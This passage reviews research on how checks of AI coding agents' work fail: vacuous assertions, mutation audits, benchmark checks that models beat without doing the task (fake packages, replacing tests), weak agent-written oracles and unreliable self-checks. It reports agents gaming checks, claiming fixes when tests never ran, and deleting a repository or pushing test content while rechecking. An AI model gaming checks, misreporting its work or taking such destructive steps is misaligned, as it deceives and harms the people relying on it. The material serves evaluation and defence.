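One test input was the invented case "Smith v. Jones, 500 F.3d 100". The abbreviation "F.3d" was not in the reference file, so step 3 found no citation, step 4 had nothing to compare, and the check passed. An invented citation is more likely than a real one to name a reporter missing from the file, so the check was more likely to skip the citations that users most needed it to catch.

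The document exists and contains text, so checking for its existence would not help here. Requiring at least one match would help only a little, since a document with one known citation and one invented one could still pass. The search has to recognise citations by their general form, without relying on the list they are later checked against. A citation to an unfamiliar reporter would then at least appear in the results.

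The authors scanned 2,811 test functions for their own software and found 14 with vacuous assertions. These included both code forms described earlier, the loop that never runs and the list of bad items that stays empty. To confirm the fault, they disabled the code that registers the agent's tools, and three security tests still passed. One of them required that no tool accept a file path, which is true when there are no tools.

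An author wrote one of the 14 on a day spent fixing such faults in the catalogue. The first version of the scanner missed it because it recognised only the loop. The corrected scanner must flag a deliberately vacuous test on every run, so a change that disables the scan causes a failure. Fourteen out of 2,811 is a small share, but the scan looked only for these two forms and would miss, for example, a precise assertion about the wrong property.

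### From no false accepts to 23.3%

After the repairs, the checks accepted none of the 171 destroyed files and none of the 38 mutants that the agents had written. Zero misses out of 209 does not prove that the false-accept rate is zero. The authors report a 95% upper limit of 1.8%, based on the Wilson interval, a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. When there are no misses in n trials, its upper limit is

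```
z² / (n + z²),   with z = 1.96
```

For n = 209, this is 3.84/212.84, or 1.8%. The formula treats the mutants as independent trials, even though an empty file, a blank file and a file of filler text test nearly the same thing.

The paper describes the result of zero as saturation. The researchers had used these mutants to find the defects and then repaired the checks until the mutants no longer passed. Rerunning the mutants could show that the repairs worked, but not how many defects of other kinds remained.

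To find out, they left the repaired checks unchanged and made a new kind of mutant that kept a file's structure but removed its content. Data files kept their required fields with nothing in them, documents kept their headings with no text below, and programs kept their functions with empty bodies. None of the first three destructive edits could produce such a file.

| | First mechanical family, after repair | New family, same checks |
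|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | 57 | 54 |
| Defective mutants | 171 | 60 |
| Wrongly accepted | 0 | 14 (23.3%) |
| 95% interval | up to 2.2% | 14.4% to 35.4% |
| Correct mutants wrongly rejected | 0 of 62 | 0 of 35 |

The new family originally had 67 mutants classed as defective, and the checks accepted 21 of them. A comparison of those 21 with the requirements of their tasks showed that seven were not defective. One task, for example, required that no test contain a fixed waiting time, and emptying the functions had removed the waits. Removing these seven from both counts left 14 of 60.

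The inspection covered only the mutants that had passed. If some of the 46 that failed were also mislabelled, removing them would raise the rate above 23.3%. Another kind of mutant would also give a different rate. Nobody knows how often agents hollow out files in practice.

Ten of the 14 wrong passes were vacuous in the ordinary way. For example, an empty list passed a rule that every data set must have an approved licence. Three others involved legal documents. The authors had already found and repaired a check on operating manuals that accepted seven headings with nothing below them. Their checks on privacy policies, confidentiality agreements and data-processing agreements had the same fault, but nobody had repaired those. Emptying the whole file had not exposed the fault, because that removed the headings too, and all four checks correctly rejected the file.

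### Requiring the work to exist

The usual repair for a vacuous check is to require that the item being checked exists, but in the audit, one remaining item was not always enough. The agents that wrote mutants often deleted the offending item, such as an objective with no measurable target or a package without a fixed version, and left the others. The remaining list was not empty, and every item on it was correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired these checks by requiring as many items as the original file had.

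Such a minimum can cause false rejects, for example when an agent rightly removes a package that the program no longer uses. The reference lists of known releases and reporters are therefore treated as incomplete, so a check may reject an item that contradicts a list but not one that is merely missing from it. This avoids some false rejects but lets some invented items through.

The repaired checks rejected none of the 62 harmless mutants in the first family or the 35 in the second, which puts upper limits of 5.8% and 9.9% on the rate of rejecting such mutants. The mutants were all small edits to work that the check had already accepted, so these results provide little information about how often the checks would reject correct solutions that look quite different, including ones with fewer items than the original.

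People who write checks may also be less aware of false rejects than of false accepts. Before building the mutants, the researchers had found six defects by hand. The checks' documentation described three of the four false accepts but neither of the two false rejects, one of which was a check refusing a valid way of marking an incompatible change in a commit message. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the researchers' explanation is plausible: programmers knowingly ignore some bad cases, but they usually reject a valid case because they never thought of it.

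### Testing the checker, and testing one's own

Hill applied mutation to a checker rather than to the work it checks. The checker was Hill's own verifier for published bundles of results, which can refuse a bundle at many points in its code. Hill disabled these refusals one at a time and ran the verifier's tests after each change. In 75 of 112 cases, no test failed.

The tests had not shown that these 75 refusals worked. The verifier did not necessarily accept bad bundles in 75 ways, because a refusal can work without a test. Adding tests for the four faults that Hill had found by hand raised the number of protected refusals from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119. The total grew because the repairs had added new refusals, and none of the original 75 became protected. Hill then wrote a test for each unprotected refusal, which raised the number protected to 112 of 119. That increase follows partly from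 the method, because Hill wrote the tests to catch the same deletions that the score counts.

Hill also reports seven occasions when the measuring tools reported success without measuring anything, once with a perfect score. Testing a tool on a known defect first, as Bhardwaj and colleagues do with their scanner, can expose this kind of failure.

In both audits, people examined their own systems. The audits are good evidence that these faults exist in software that its developers had reviewed and tested, especially where readers can rerun the cases, but they do not establish how common the faults are elsewhere. The auditors also had a stake in the results, because each audit demonstrates a measuring method that looks useful if the score is poor before repair and good afterwards.

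An audit by insiders can also miss whole classes of fault. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave their software to two commercial AI agents that had not written it. Working separately, the agents found three self-attested checks, in which the party being judged supplied the deciding value. The researchers' mutants could not have exposed these faults, because every mutant changed the agent's files and the faults were in the code that read or tested the results. Hill's study began after an outside engineer showed that the verifier accepted false numbers.

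### Checks that examine the wrong thing

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit, reported in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, of five collections of tasks for agents that work in a computer terminal. They asked three leading models to get full marks on 1,860 tasks without doing the work. The models could not see the checks' source code. A language model, with some human review, judged which attempts had succeeded dishonestly. This review confirmed 3,632 such attempts across 409 tasks, or 22% of those audited. In Terminal Bench 2.0, which developers commonly use to compare leading models, 47 of 89 tasks had at least one such attempt.

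The 22% is the share of checks that a determined agent could get past, not a false-accept rate. These models kept looking for wrong work that would pass, whereas a mutant is a single piece of wrong work made without regard to whether it will pass. An ordinary agent would get past the checks less often. A task without a confirmed exploit may still have a weak check, since another attacker might succeed.

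The count covers every way of getting full marks without doing the task, so it includes tampering with the tests as well as exploiting mismatched checks. Some of the exploits were of the second kind. In one task, the models succeeded separately with fake packages, fake processes and fake programs, which work when a check looks for something by name but never uses it.

Three invented cases show how a check can observe something close to the claimed property and still miss it:

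| Claimed property | What the check observes | Wrong work that passes | What a matching check would observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server refuses unencrypted connections | The configuration file contains the required setting | The setting is in a comment, which the server ignores | An unencrypted connection attempt, which the server must refuse |
| A damaged disk image is healthy again | A file named `disk_healthy.img` exists | The damaged image under a new name | A file-system scan, and files read from the image |
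| A second copy of the disk exists | Reading the new path returns the same data as the original | A link that redirects to the original | The new path read while the original is unavailable |

The check in the last row compares every byte and would reject an empty or damaged copy. It still passes the link because it doesn't test whether the copy would survive the loss of the original, which is what the user wants.

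The mutants that agents wrote for Bhardwaj and colleagues include real cases of the same kind. A contract kept a required heading but denied the obligation in the text below it. A scan for stored passwords passed after the agent renamed the field from `password` to `passwd`. A check that packages had fixed version numbers accepted a version that nobody had released. Bhardwaj and colleagues first classified four of the evasions as impossible to detect mechanically, then found a way to detect each one. For instance, they could compare the invented version number with a list of real releases.

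Zeng and colleagues also tried to repair such checks automatically. They first moved each check to a separate environment and copied only the agent's expected output there, so that the agent could not edit the check. A model weaker than Claude Opus 5 then repeatedly searched for exploits and proposed repairs. They accepted a repair only if known honest solutions still passed, a new agent could still solve the task honestly, and a review found that the repair had not weakened the check. The table shows the results when Claude Opus 5 attempted 102 tasks with the repaired checks.

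| State of the checks | Attacks that succeed without guidance | Attacks that succeed when the model can read the check | Honest attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| In a separate environment | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| One round of repair, without these safeguards | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| One round of repair, with them | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Repeated rounds, with them | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

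Separating the check from the agent more than halved the success of unguided attacks but made little difference when the attacker could read the check. One reason is that the first version of this separation copied too much. For a task on Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, it copied the whole project directory, so the agent's tests could still replace the real ones. A check can also examine the wrong thing even if nobody can edit it.

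The single round of repair without safeguards blocked more attacks than the round with safeguards, but the share of honest attempts that passed fell by about 11 percentage points from its level after separation. Even the best version let 63% of attacks through when the model could read the check.

### Running the check before the work

An easy way to find a worthless check is to run it before anybody has done the work and require it to fail. In the shop, `go test -run TestRefundOnce` returns zero before the agent has touched the refund function, because no test matches the name. A test for whether the shop refuses to refund an unpaid order also passes beforehand if that part of the function already worked. If either check passes before the work, passing afterward is no evidence that the agent fixed double refunds.

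Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, use this idea when an agent writes new terminal tasks. Each task has several parts, and each part has a key step where the usual approach goes wrong in that particular software. The agent has to write a set of checks V that gives these results, where 1 is a pass:

```
V(state before the part)             = 0
V(state after all but the key step)  = 0
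V(state after the complete solution) = 1
```

The second condition is stricter than the first, because a check that a certain file exists may fail before the work and pass once the agent creates an empty file. The checks must also observe results through the running software, for example by sending a request to a service and reading the response, which makes mismatches less likely.

The authors accepted or rejected tasks based only on the third condition. They measured the other two afterwards by replaying reference solutions with parts removed. The checks failed before the work was done in 601 of 602 parts, and failed without the key step in 598 of 604. These rates are high for checks written by a language model, but the replays used incomplete versions of one known solution, not the variety of wrong work that other agents might produce.

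A set of checks fails here if any check in it fails, so one good check can satisfy the first two conditions even if all the others are vacuous. Running each check separately would expose the vacuous ones, but some valid checks, such as a test that ordinary refunds still go through, should also pass both before and after the work.

A check can fail before the agent does any work and still be vacuous. The check on the ledger's totals fails on the original ledger, where they do not match, but passes on an empty one. To find this fault, someone has to run the check again with the agent's files emptied.

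### When a check cannot tell

A check can also return a third result when there is nothing to check. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, tested whether coding agents follow the contribution rules of 12 software projects, using 823 small checks built from those rules. One rule limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. If an agent makes no commit, it is vacuously true that every commit message is short enough.

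Each of their checks has two parts. The first selects the items the rule applies to, such as the commits an agent made. If it selects none, the rule does not apply and the check neither passes nor fails. The second part marks the rule as satisfied or violated for each selected item, or as undetermined when the records do not contain enough evidence. Before using a check, they ran it on an example that follows the rule, one that breaks it, and one in which the first part selects nothing.

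Counting inapplicable rules separately makes a large difference to the totals. With one of the two agent programs tested, about 24% of the rules applied on average, and the agents followed about 56% of those. If the checks had counted every inapplicable rule as a pass, the compliance rate would have been roughly 89%. Two software engineers reviewed 150 of the checks and accepted about 87%.

A check may hide failures if it can return "could not run" as well as pass or fail. When Bhardwaj and colleagues first ran all 233 mechanical mutants, 84 came back as "could not run", because 24 of their checks gave that result for an empty or malformed file from the agent. The measuring program left those 84 difficult cases out of the false-accept rate, which made the rate look perfect. If a supervising program also ignored "could not run" results, an agent could avoid a failure by deleting its work.

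The solution depends on who was responsible for the missing file. A check may report that it could not run only if somebody started it incorrectly or if one of its own files is missing or unreadable. If the agent's file is missing or damaged, the check has to judge that as part of the agent's work. In the shop, a deleted refund function should count as a failure, while a missing list of test orders that the shop maintains should stop the run and alert a person.

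## Tests written by coding agents in public repositories

The audits examined checks that people had written to judge agents. Agents also write tests, usually in the same pull request as the code. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers can merge (accept) or reject. Many projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code repositories, are public, so researchers can see what tests agents submit in ordinary work.

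### Oracles in agents' test files

*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) looked for test oracles in 33,596 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests come from AIDev, a public dataset, and cover 2,807 repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars each. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Codex wrote 65% of them.

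The unit of the study is a patch, meaning all the lines that one pull request adds to one test file. A program searched 86,156 patches for the assertion patterns of common test frameworks. It counted a patch as strong if the added lines compare a value with another, check for an error, a type or the contents of a collection, or combine these. A patch is weak if it has no assertion at all, or if it only does one of the following:

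- checks that something exists
- asserts that something is true without comparing a value
- checks that the code called a mock, a stand-in for a real component such as the payment provider
- compares the output with a stored copy of earlier output

By this definition, 80.2% of the patches were weak. Two of the researchers labelled 384 patches by hand, and the program chose the same category as they did for 86.7% of them. "Strong" describes only the form of an assertion, so a test asserting that 1 equals 1 would count as strong.

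Strong oracles appeared in 18.2% of patches for new features, 25.6% for bug fixes and 24.9% for work on tests. Banik and colleagues suggest that agents write better oracles when testing is an explicit goal. That would explain why strong oracles are more common in test work than in feature work, but not why they are slightly more common in bug fixes than in test work. The dataset doesn't link these results to the prompts, so nobody can tell whether a user asked for thorough tests, asked for none or left the choice to the agent.

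The 80.2% probably overstates the problem, because the program examined only added lines. If an agent changes the order price in the setup of `TestRefundOnce` and leaves its assertion alone, the patch counts as weak even though the test is still sound. New test files avoid this problem because the patch contains the whole file. The share of new files with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. These figures don't reliably rank the agents, because they aren't adjusted for differences in tasks and programming languages.

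### Agents' tests and human-written tests

Banik and colleagues had no human-written tests for comparison, so they did not measure whether people do any better. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for Java in *Testing with Coding Agents*. They collected 114,134 pull requests merged in 391 repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 18,375 carried a trace of one of the same five agents, such as a branch name or a co-author line. The other 95,759 form the human group, although some may have involved an agent that left no trace.

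Each repository had at least ten pull requests by agents and ten others, which allowed comparisons within the same project. Across all repositories, agents' pull requests changed test code about as often as the others, at 60.1% and 59.4%. For changes of the same size in a typical repository, the predicted rates were 55.0% for agents' pull requests and 45.8% for the others. This gap was not visible in the overall figures because agents' pull requests were concentrated in projects that test less.

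Milanese and colleagues examined individual test methods for oracles. A method has an oracle if its own body contains an assertion or a check on a mock, or if it declares that it expects an exception. Of the 130,067 test methods that agents' pull requests added, 6.4% had no oracle, compared with 10.6% of the 266,954 in the human group.

The researchers express the difference as an odds ratio. Agents' pull requests added 93.6 tests with an oracle for every 6.4 without, which gives odds of 14.6. The human group's odds were 8.4, so the raw ratio is about 1.7. Their statistical model, which compares tests of equal length within a repository, gives 1.71, with a 95% interval from 1.29 to 2.26. The ratio also exceeds 1 in each of three situations:

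| Where the test was added | Odds ratio, agents to humans |
|---|---|
| It calls production code that the same pull request changed | 1.82 |
| The pull request changed production code, but the researchers found no link to the test | 1.61 |
| The pull request changed only tests | 2.42 |

Nearly all tests by both agents and humans have an oracle. For a typical pull request, the model predicts that 99.77% of agents' tests and 99.60% of humans' tests have one, so the odds ratio of 1.82 does not mean that agents' tests have an oracle 1.82 times as often. Most tests without an oracle come from a few pull requests that each contain many of them.

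An agent could also weaken an existing test, for example by deleting an assertion that fails. Of the test methods modified in agents' pull requests, 0.79% (458) lost their oracle, compared with 0.49% (1,658) in the human group. These losses were concentrated in a few projects. By the model's estimates, a test's odds of losing its oracle are far lower with agents than with people in a typical repository, but agents strip oracles more often than people in 22% of repositories. Milanese and colleagues draw no conclusion about which group weakens tests more. They did not inspect the cases, and some may be harmless edits that moved an assertion into another function.

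Two smaller comparisons use the same dataset as Banik and colleagues, AIDev, so they are not fully independent of that study. In *Beyond Test Presence*, Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026) classified the assertions in Python test files and found that 85.37% were strong in agents' pull requests and 88.1% in people's. These percentages exclude tests without assertions. The researchers read each file in full, so a file from an agent's pull request may include assertions that people wrote earlier. Their program could not classify 11.58% of the agents' assertions and 1.46% of people's, a larger difference than the gap in strong assertions.

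*Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) studied ten TypeScript projects and counted a test as an agent's only if the agent had written every line. Those tests had a median of two assertions, while the other tests had a median of one. A second assertion adds little if it repeats the first or checks something irrelevant.

### How the two main results fit together

Agents can submit many test patches without a strong oracle and still write tests with an oracle more often than people do. The two research groups counted different things in different collections of code:

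| | Banik and colleagues | Milanese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Lines added to one test file | One added test method |
| Enough to count | A compared value, or a check on an error, type or contents | Any assertion, check on a mock or expected exception |
| Human comparison | None | Pull requests from the same repositories |
| Languages | Many, including Python, TypeScript and Go | Java |
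| Repositories | At least 100 stars | Median of 3 stars |
| Pull requests | Merged and unmerged, to July 2025 | Merged only, to April 2026 |

A Python version of the shop's test shows how much the definition matters:

```python
def test_refund_once():
    order = paid_order(50)
    refund(order)
    refund(order)
    assert order is not None
```

The next table shows how this last line and four possible replacements count under each definition. Milanese and colleagues studied only Java, so their column shows how the Java equivalent of each line would count.

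| Last line | Strong in Banik and colleagues' terms | Oracle in Milanese and colleagues' terms | Fails if the shop pays twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert order is not None` | No | Yes | No |
| `assert order.price == 50` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `pay.assert_called_once()` | No | Yes | Yes |
| `check_paid_once(order)` | No | No | Yes, if the helper compares the amounts |
| `assert money_paid_out(order) == 50` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

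A test like the first line counts as having an oracle in one study and as weak in the other. The second line is strong in form but checks the wrong property, because the order's price stays at 50 however many times the shop pays.

In the third line, `pay` is a mock that records each call. The test doesn't check any amounts, but it would catch the double refund. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' test commits (saved sets of changes) add mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. But mocks explain little of the disagreement between the two main studies. When Banik and colleagues counted checks on mocks and stored output as strong, the share of weak patches changed by less than one percentage point.

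The fourth line calls a helper, a function that several tests share. If the helper was already in the project, neither counting method detects the comparison inside it. This could favour agents in the comparison with humans, because 24.8% of human-written tests call helpers and only 20.6% of agents' tests do. That 4.2-point gap happens to equal the gap in tests without an oracle, so helpers could account for the whole raw difference if the additional human tests that call them keep all their assertions in the helpers. Milanese and colleagues suggest that helpers may explain part of the difference, but they did not measure how much.

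Even Claude Code's rate on new test files, 67%, is far below the 93.6% of agents' Java tests that have an oracle. Counting whole files should narrow this gap, because a file with twenty tests counts as strong if it has one strong assertion. The stricter definition should widen it, and the languages, dates and projects differ too. Nobody has applied both definitions to the same tests, so the size of each effect is unknown. It is also unclear why the rates for Codex and Claude Code are so far apart, or why the tests that lost their oracles cluster in a few projects.

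### Code that runs without being checked

Test coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. Suppose the agent forgot the early return in the refund function, so every call pays the customer. The five-line test above runs every line of that function, and the shop pays out 100. The test passes because the order still exists afterwards, and a coverage tool reports 100%. The tool records only which of the existing lines ran, so it can't report the missing early return as untested.

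Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, since a test cannot check a line that it never runs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,882 Java and Python pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Only 49.6% of those that changed production code also changed tests.

The researchers then measured coverage for merged pull requests in the 44 repositories they could build. They ran each project's whole test suite and noted which of the agent's new lines ran. If the agent had changed any tests, they undid those changes and ran the suite again to see how much coverage the agent's tests had added.

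The existing tests ran 61.5% of the agents' new lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the new lines. For these pull requests, passing the existing tests can show that older behaviour still works, but it is almost no evidence that the new code works.

The tests that agents wrote helped, but less than one might expect from their presence. The table covers only pull requests in which the agent changed both code and tests, so its first row differs from the figures above.

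| Average share of new lines | Java (64 pull requests) | Python (605 pull requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Run by existing tests | 70.5% | 24.8% |
| Additional share run with the agent's tests | 15.6% | 9.6% |
| Run by no test | 13.9% | 65.5% |

Coverage rose in only 35.9% of these Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones. In many of the other Java cases, existing tests already ran every new line, so coverage could not rise. About three quarters of the Python pull requests that did not increase coverage of the agent's code still added new tests. Dipongkor and colleagues conclude that these tests exercised other code, but do not establish why. Tests that the runner never found, or that could not start in the researchers' setup, would produce the same figures.

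Error-handling code had some of the lowest coverage. Tests never ran 81.0% of the new lines in Python's error-handling blocks or 86.0% in Java's, though the Java figure is based on 43 lines. In the refund function, such code might run when the payment provider refuses a transfer, and a bug there could make the shop record a refund that never happened.

Test coverage is poor in pull requests from both agents and humans. Milanese and colleagues ran the test suites for 3,619 pull requests from 95 repositories. When a pull request changed both production code and tests, the suite ran a predicted 51.3% of the new lines of production code in agents' pull requests and 48.1% in humans', a difference that could be due to chance.

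They did find a gap in pull requests that changed only tests, where the agents' tests ran 44.5% of the lines in the classes they reached and the human group's ran 55.6%. Only 11 repositories had such pull requests from both groups, so the result needs to be checked on a larger sample. Yoshimoto and colleagues found no clear disadvantage for agents in TypeScript, but their coverage figures come from just 59 agent commits in three projects.

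### Reviewers and later defects

In figures from Banik and colleagues, maintainers merged 72.6% of pull requests whose tests were all weak, but only 59.7% of those with at least one test file that combined several kinds of strong assertion. At first sight, this is the opposite of what might be expected if reviewers relied on tests.

The better-tested pull requests also had 4.2 times as many added lines and 2.4 times as much review activity. After adjusting for size, agent, task type, language and the repository's popularity, Banik and colleagues found that pull requests with strong assertions had higher odds of being merged (odds ratio 1.28). This association may not be causal, because an experienced developer might both ask the agent for better tests and submit changes that maintainers want anyway.

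Review records do not show whether anyone relied on the tests. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), among the agents' pull requests with a recorded review, 57.63% were reviewed only by other agents and 8.08% only by people. But a maintainer can read a change closely without commenting, or approve it after glancing at the test result, and the public record may look the same in both cases.

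These studies also did not check whether weak tests let defects through. A pull request with weak tests may contain correct code, or an older test may catch any defect. To link a defect to a weak test, researchers would have to find the pull request that introduced the defect and show that a stronger test would have caught it. Milanese and colleagues name mutation testing as a next step, as do Yoshimoto and colleagues.

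## Experiments on agents that check their own work

A repository shows which tests an agent left behind, but not what the agent concluded from running them. In an experiment, researchers can grade the work with hidden tests, which the agent cannot see, and compare the results with the agent's own check.

### How often a self-check misses an error

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, ran ten models three times each on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. All ten worked through the same simple program for sending commands to a terminal, and its basic instructions did not ask them to check finished work. The researchers analysed each run in four steps:

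1. Three language models read the record of the run and located the first point at which the agent had a complete solution.
2. The same three models judged whether the agent then checked that solution, and whether the output showed an error. The majority decided.
3. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official tests on the result.
4. They compared this with the official result at the end of the run.

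An agent counted as having checked its solution if it obtained outside evidence about at least one requirement. Running the program on an example or listing a directory to see whether a file existed counted, but writing that the solution looked correct did not. By this lenient standard, agents checked their work after 99.5% of their complete solutions.

| | Average of ten models | Lowest and highest model |
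|---|---|---|
| First complete solutions that were correct | 32% | 12% to 49% |
| Wrong solutions in which the check showed an error | 61% | 49% to 72% |
| Correct solutions in which the check showed no error | 90% | 87% to 93% |
| Solutions with a passing check that were correct | 52% | 30% to 67% |
| Detected errors that the agent had repaired by the end | 49% | 24% to 76% |
| Final solutions that were correct | 57% | 27% to 79% |

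These self-checks therefore have a false-accept rate α of about 39%, if the few checks without a usable result count as misses, and a false-reject rate β of about 10%. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by roughly 0.90/0.39, or 2.3, which raises a user's confidence from 32% to just over 50%.

Stronger models did not catch a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5's checks exposed 50% of its wrong solutions, while those of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, exposed 70%. One plausible reason is that the errors a strong model still makes are harder to notice. Solutions that passed GPT-5.5's checks were still more likely to be correct (64%, against 30% for Qwen3.5-9B) because far more of GPT-5.5's first attempts were right.

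The 61% figure favors the agents in one respect, because the judges counted an error as shown whenever the output visibly contradicted a requirement, even if the agent overlooked it. Some of the unrepaired errors may therefore be ones that the agent never noticed. On the other hand, the figure covers only the first round of checks on the first complete solution, and many agents kept working after that. On 20 runs that people had labelled, each judge agreed with the human labels between 77% and 87% of the time.

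Luo and colleagues then tried to teach three smaller models to check better. Each small model worked on a task until it had a complete solution, which a stronger model, GLM-5.2, then checked and repaired. They kept only the runs that ended in success and trained the small model on GLM-5.2's part. For comparison, they trained other copies on runs that GLM-5.2 had done from start to finish. All the training tasks were terminal tasks, so SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, tests whether the skill carries over.

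| Model and benchmark | Original model | Trained on whole runs | Trained on takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, Terminal-Bench | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Terminal-Bench | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SWE-bench Verified | 62.0% | 36.1% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SWE-bench Verified | 70.5% | 64.1% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, SWE-bench Verified | 65.7% | 53.5% | 70.0% |

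Takeover training raised success on Terminal-Bench by an average of 12.7 percentage points. About 5.5 of those points came from better first solutions, even though the models had trained only on the steps that follow a first solution. The other 7.2 came from later checking and repair. It is unclear from this breakdown whether the models noticed more errors, repaired more of the errors they noticed, or both.

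### What an agent concludes from a pass

An agent can misreport what a check established even when the check gives the right result. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) gave language models records of test runs and asked them to state what had happened, whether the check had passed, and what followed. Gao tested two models on 16 checks, varying whether the run record was complete or missing and whether the model saw the original bug report, which gave 128 responses.

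Six responses were unusable. The other 122 all gave the right verdict on the check, but 16 misreported facts about the run, and another 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the record supported. An evaluation that scored only verdicts would have found no errors among the 122. The shop's agent would be overclaiming in the same way if it correctly reported that `TestRefundOnce` passed and added that two simultaneous requests are safe.

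A model can also report the facts correctly but fail to give the right verdict. In an earlier experiment by Gao, the model Qwen3 reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses but gave the right verdict in only 32. In eight cases, it had the facts it needed but declined to give a verdict.

A different problem arises when the agent's change affects how the test gets its evidence. One of Gao's repair tasks concerned Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often collect output in a buffer before sending it on, and a flush sends it immediately. Django wraps the output stream in its own object, and calling flush on that object had no effect. The project's test for the repair writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, then checks that the underlying stream received a flush at some point.

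Qwen3-Coder-30B made every write trigger a flush, but the explicit flush call remained ineffective. The test still passed because the writes before and after the call produced the flush it checked for. Gao then cleared the record after a write, called flush, and checked for a new event. A second follow-up used an output object that accepts text but has no flush function.

| Version | Project's test | Explicit flush reaches the stream | Output object without flush |
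|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | Fails | No | Works |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B's repair | Passes | No | Crashes |
| Devstral Small 2's repair | Passes | Yes | Works |

Running the test before the work would not have exposed this, because the test correctly fails on the original code. The assertion is also reasonable, but it checks only that a flush happened, while the claim is that this particular call causes one.

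An edit can stop the tests from starting. On another Django task, Devstral changed a function that the test runner uses, and neither requested test ran. The agent reported a fix anyway. Qwen also broke the runner in three attempts on the same task, but did not claim success in any of them. These cases come from 118 repair attempts on 31 tasks by two fairly small models, and Gao does not present them as an estimate of how often this happens.

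### Asking for another check, or sending a reviewer

If agents miss many of their own errors, their harness (the program that gives a model tools and decides when its work is finished) could prompt them to look again. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of doing this with seven models. They ran each model three times per task, on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench and a selection from SWE-bench Verified. Without any intervention, the models solved 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

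| What the harness does | Terminal-Bench, change in points | SWE-bench Verified, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Adds checking instructions to the system prompt | +3.3 | +3.9 |
| At the end, asks the agent to inspect its changes | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| At the end, asks it to run and check the work | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Makes the same request with the authority of a system message | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Rejects the finished work, with time reserved for repair | +6.0 | +6.2 |
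| Sends the work to a separate reviewer (four designs) | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

Asking agents to inspect their changes barely helped on average. On Terminal-Bench, the typical model took 4 to 6 further steps after that request, compared with 12 to 19 after a rejection. Rejected agents also changed files in 86% to 96% of cases. This extra work made the rejection designs cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as no intervention. Review cost at most 1.25 times as much as no intervention, including the agent's revisions.

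The effect varied widely between models. Asking agents to run and check their work raised Qwen3.8-Max's success rate on Terminal-Bench by 12.0 percentage points and lowered DeepSeek V4-Flash's by 10.7. With 31 tasks and three runs of each, one percentage point for one model is roughly one run, so the ranking of designs with similar results is uncertain. The researchers chose the tasks to cover a range of difficulty, so the gains on a full benchmark could differ.

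An extra check can also damage correct work. In one task, the agent had to set up a server that publishes files from several branches of a repository. When prompted to recheck its work, Kimi-K2.7-Code pushed test content to the published branches and left it there, so it failed a task that it had passed without the prompt. When instructed to verify its work, Qwen3.7-Max deleted the repository to prepare another test and lost part of the deployment set-up. A check on the shop would have the same fault if it paid out a real refund and did not reverse it.

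The reviewer in these experiments was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a cheap model that started with a fresh context. It received the task and could run commands in the agent's environment, but it was not allowed to change the work. It sent its findings back to the agent, which made the repairs. The reviewer differed from every agent it reviewed in both model and context, so the results do not show which difference helped. Adding reviewers raised the Terminal-Bench score further, from 62.7% with one to 65.8% with four.

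Zhang and colleagues also tested 18 visual tasks, such as making a playable game. People compared the results without knowing which design had produced each one. The four review designs beat no intervention by a net 13 to 24 percentage points. The three designs in which the agent checked itself ranged from a net loss of 3 points to a net gain of 3.

### Proxies and shared mistakes

An additional check can be worthless if it tests a proxy, an easily observed result that stands in for the claimed property, and a wrong answer would produce the same result. It can also be worthless if the reviewer makes the same mistake as the worker and so approves what the worker got wrong.

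Several agents in the harness experiments accepted a proxy as evidence that they had completed their task. In one task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to repair a document's layout by replacing words, and only some replacements were allowed. It confirmed that the document compiled, but a document with forbidden replacements can also compile. In another, DeepSeek V4-Flash had to make a database query faster. It confirmed that its version returned the same output as the original, a check that the original slow query would also pass, but it missed the requirement on running time.

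An agent can look for this problem before it runs anything by naming a likely wrong answer and working out what the check would print for it. For the database task, the obvious wrong answer is the unchanged query. If the check would print the same output for that query as for a correct one, the agent also needs to measure how long the query takes.

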